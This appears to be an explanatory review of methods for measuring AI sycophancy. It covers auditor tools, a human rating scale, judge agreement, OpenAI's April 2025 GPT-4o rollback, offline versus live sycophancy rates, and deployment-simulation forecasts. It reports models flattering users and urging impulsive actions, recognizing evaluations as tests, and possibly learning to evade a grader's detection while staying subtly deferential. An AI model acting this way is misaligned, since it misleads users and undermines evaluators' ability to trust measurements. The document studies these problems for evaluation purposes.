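Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, has one model audit another. The auditor gets a short instruction about what to probe, invents a situation, and talks to the model being tested over several turns. A grader then scores the transcript. An auditor can find failures that nobody thought to script, but every model gets a different conversation, so scores are harder to compare.

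Tim, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, used Petri to check whether the values a model favors in single replies predict those it favors in longer conversations. The single replies came from a dataset of 43,960 chat questions that set two values against each other. From these, Tim estimated a strength θ for each value in each model, using the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies some chess ratings:

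P(value 1 beats value 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ1 − θ2))

For Grok-4, the estimated strengths of "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" differ by 7.10, so dramatic craft should win 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, they differ by 1.73, for a predicted win rate of 85%. Tim then ran 20 pairs of values through Petri four times each, for about $150 in total. The value with the higher estimated strength scored higher more often than chance. This pattern was less reliable for GPT-4.1-mini, whose estimated preferences were weaker.

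The conditions favored a positive result, because Tim chose four models with fairly predictable values and chose pairs with large expected differences. Neither test had answer options, so the result is about conversation length, not answer format. It still suggests that a tester should trust a predicted preference more when the model holds it strongly.

### Ratings by people

Batzner and colleagues argue that sycophancy is something people perceive, so a study hasn't shown it without evidence from people. They suggest that studies lacking this evidence use terms like "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" instead. Only one of the papers they reviewed used human raters, who judged overall performance.

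*The Social Sycophancy Scale* helps to fill this gap. Its developers began with 30 statements about a chatbot's behavior and reduced them to eight over three studies, with 291, 291 and 295 participants. Each participant read one conversation between a user, A, and a chatbot, and rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The developers used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. It produced three factors:

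- Uncritical agreement has three statements, including "Supported A's viewpoint".
- Obsequiousness has three, including "Showed excessive flattery".
- Excitement has two, including "Appeared excited to engage with A".

The third study tested this structure on new participants and conversations. Three factors fit the ratings much better than one did. Most measures of fit were acceptable, but the RMSEA was .11, just above the usual limit of .10, mainly because two statements about disagreement overlapped.

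To validate the scale, the developers compared chatbots told to flatter the user with chatbots told to challenge the user. The flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 in the second study and 3.94 in the third, compared with 2.70 and 2.92 for the others. The chatbots were designed to behave very differently, so the scale may not separate two ordinary assistants as well. Participants also judged someone else's conversation, and people may be slower to notice flattery when it is aimed at them.

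Human ratings are slow to collect, and participants in the later studies received £1.80 for reading and rating one conversation. The developers therefore had three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, apply the scale to 838 conversations. The table shows how much higher the flattering chatbots scored than the challenging ones on each factor.

| Factor | People, second study | People, third study | Three model raters |
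|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 1.76 | 1.19 | 2.24 to 2.55 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65 | 1.27 | 1.97 to 2.45 |
| Excitement | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1.85 to 2.21 |

People's ratings of excitement differed little between the chatbots, but the models' ratings differed by about two points, nearly as much as for the other factors. The models may have applied one overall impression to every statement. Their ratings therefore showed which chatbot was sycophantic but, unlike people's ratings, not in what way. The comparison isn't exact, because people rated only a sample of the 838 conversations and the models also received an example for each point on the scale.

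### How well judges agree with people

Researchers who check a judge against people often report kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when sycophancy is uncommon. If 9% of replies are sycophantic, a judge that labels every reply as not sycophantic will agree with the correct labels 91% of the time. Chance agreement is also 91%, so the judge's kappa is zero.

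By this measure, the judges in ELEPHANT and in the audit by Gupta and colleagues both came close to human consistency. The audit judge's kappa was 0.93 on replies that all four annotators labeled the same way, so most of its disagreements were on replies that the annotators also disagreed about among themselves.

High average agreement can hide frequent disagreement on hard cases. The two judges in the triage study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues usually agreed, but they agreed on only 13 of the 24 answers that a doctor audited, many of which were deliberately difficult. The doctor's label matched at least one judge on 14 of the 23 answers with a usable comparison, and both judges on only 4. Much of that disagreement was about what the right advice was, not what the model had said.

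In AISI's experiment, the choice of judge affected the final score more than the choice of model or topic did. Both judges still found more sycophancy after statements than after questions, so a tester can trust comparisons within one judge's scores more than the scores themselves.

These agreement figures answer only part of the objection. A judge can apply a written definition about as consistently as people do, but a user reading the same reply might not find it sycophantic. Asking users only partly solves this problem. Participants' ratings of uncritical agreement on *The Social Sycophancy Scale* had almost no correlation with their trust in the chatbot (−.01 and .02 in the two studies) or their willingness to use it (.01 and .07). If users respond the same way, a company that tracks only satisfaction could miss a rise in uncritical agreement.

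### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

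OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update before releasing it. Offline evaluations, which run a model on a prepared set of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the positive results and released the update.

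None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy. The company was researching related behavior, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. The failure shows that good scores on other tests, including reactions from real users, can't replace a test of deference, but it doesn't show that multiple-choice tests of deference mislead.

The A/B test may even have favored the wrong model. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its A/B tests also used thumbs ratings among their measures, so they could favor agreeable replies too. The company has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would block launches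 over behavior problems even when A/B results look good.

### Offline scores and live traffic

Three months later, OpenAI published an offline score alongside a measurement from live traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5, on prepared messages that resemble real traffic. The slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of gpt-5-main's replies was 69% lower than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paid users. The offline scores predict a similar fall:

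(0.145 − 0.052) ÷ 0.145 = 64%

This is one of the few published cases that allow a comparison between an offline sycophancy test and what users received, and the offline test did well. But it covers only one pair of models, and neither measurement was multiple-choice. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. A model can learn to avoid the deference a grader detects while keeping subtler forms. If the offline and live measurements used similar graders, both would miss those forms.

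The agreement also covers only the relative fall in sycophancy, not its level. The prepared messages were ones that could draw out a bad reply, so 0.145 doesn't estimate how often GPT-4o was sycophantic. In an addendum on sensitive conversations, OpenAI warns that its tests of emotional reliance are deliberately hard, so their error rates don't represent average traffic.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the requests, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic conversations (12% × 25% = 3% of the total, out of 9%). A test that gave every topic equal weight would produce a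 different average from the one users experience.

Anthropic also tests new models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude were sycophantic. Researchers give the new model part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, and another Claude model grades what it writes next. This is a hard test, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationships. But the selection could favor newer models, because older versions had already failed in these conversations. Researchers also checked only a small subset of the grader's labels by hand.

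### Forecasts that a developer can check

OpenAI now uses ordinary conversations to forecast behavior before a release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. Graders then measured how often 20 kinds of bad behavior occurred in the new replies and, after the release, in real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

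The simulation was mainly compared with "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods produced a forecast and the real rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Tests built from known failures may therefore predict ordinary use poorly, even when the prompts come from real users and the replies are free-form.

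Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that reflects only that rare behaviors stayed rare, since the behaviors ranged from about one case per 100,000 replies to more than a hundred. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. It also did badly on emotional reliance, one of the behaviors closest to deference. Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 32.1. The previous model's rate of 12.6 would have been slightly closer.

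Another advantage of realistic conversations is that models are less likely to recognize them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real or simulated traffic. Exam-style questions were among the cues. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could appear less deferential on multiple choice for that reason alone, but nobody has measured this for deference.

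The method simulates only one reply at a time and can't measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Outside researchers don't have access to recent traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI notes that people who agreed to share their chats may have left out the more sensitive ones, which probably include many requests for personal advice.

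### A study that could settle the question

None of these methods has yet shown whether a multiple-choice score predicts deference in real advice. To test this, a study could start with real requests in which the user holds a belief that experts have marked as right or wrong. Each model would answer every request in three formats that change one thing at a time.

| Format | Change from the previous format |
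|---|---|
| Options in view, model picks one | |
| Options in view, model writes a reply | No need to choose |
| No options, model writes a reply | No options to read |

Every format would also need a version that leaves out the user's belief, which makes six versions of each request. The researchers could then calculate a shift for each format and subtract one from another to get the effect of the format on deference:

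format effect = shift in written replies − shift in choices

All other instructions, including any length limit or ban on questions, would have to stay the same. The same judge should also score all three formats. To make this possible, the researchers could replace each letter with the option's full text before the judge reads it, and have the judge mark every answer as siding with the user, against the user or neither.

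Using one judge doesn't guarantee equal errors, because prose is harder to read than a listed option. People should therefore label a sample from each format, so that the researchers can correct the judge's rates:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarms) ÷ (share of deferential replies caught − false alarms)

Suppose the judge marks 30% of written replies as deferential. If it catches 80% of the deferential replies and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the true rate is (30 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10), or about 29%. If it catches only 50% of the deferential replies and still wrongly flags 10% of the others, the true rate is (30 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10), or 50%.

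The predictions have to be checked on real requests for advice. Each model could write the next reply in a separate set of real conversations, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, and people could rate a sample of the replies for deference. At a rate near Anthropic's 9%, about 790 conversations per model would give a margin of error of two percentage points. Developers could add the rates they see after release. The researchers should publish their predictions before looking at the outcomes and compare them with simple alternatives, such as predictions from each model's general ability, to see whether the multiple-choice test improves on them.

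The number of models matters as much as the number of questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r between the two tests, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about this many models:

n = 3 + (2.8 ÷ arctanh r)²

Here arctanh r is ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], which puts correlations on a scale where their sampling error is roughly constant.

| True correlation | Models needed |
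|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |

Gringras compared five models in both formats, and Cheng and colleagues compared eight, so either study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.7. Even with 14 models, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.27 to 0.90, which shows little more than that the correlation isn't zero. Showing that the true correlation is above 0.5 would take about 41 models with the same observed value.

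Noise in the tests increases the number of models needed. If each test has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.7 will appear as 0.56, and the study will need 23 models instead of 14. About 770 questions per model would keep the margin of error on each shift within five points, even if the answers with and without the user's belief were unrelated. With 30 models, six versions and five runs of each, that comes to nearly 700,000 short answers and replies, which is a lot but feasible for a large laboratory.

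Thirty suitable models may be harder to find. Several versions from one developer share much of their training, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Very weak models would also inflate the correlation if they did badly on everything. The researchers would do best to choose assistants that people use, from as many developers as possible, and to also report the result with each developer left out in turn.
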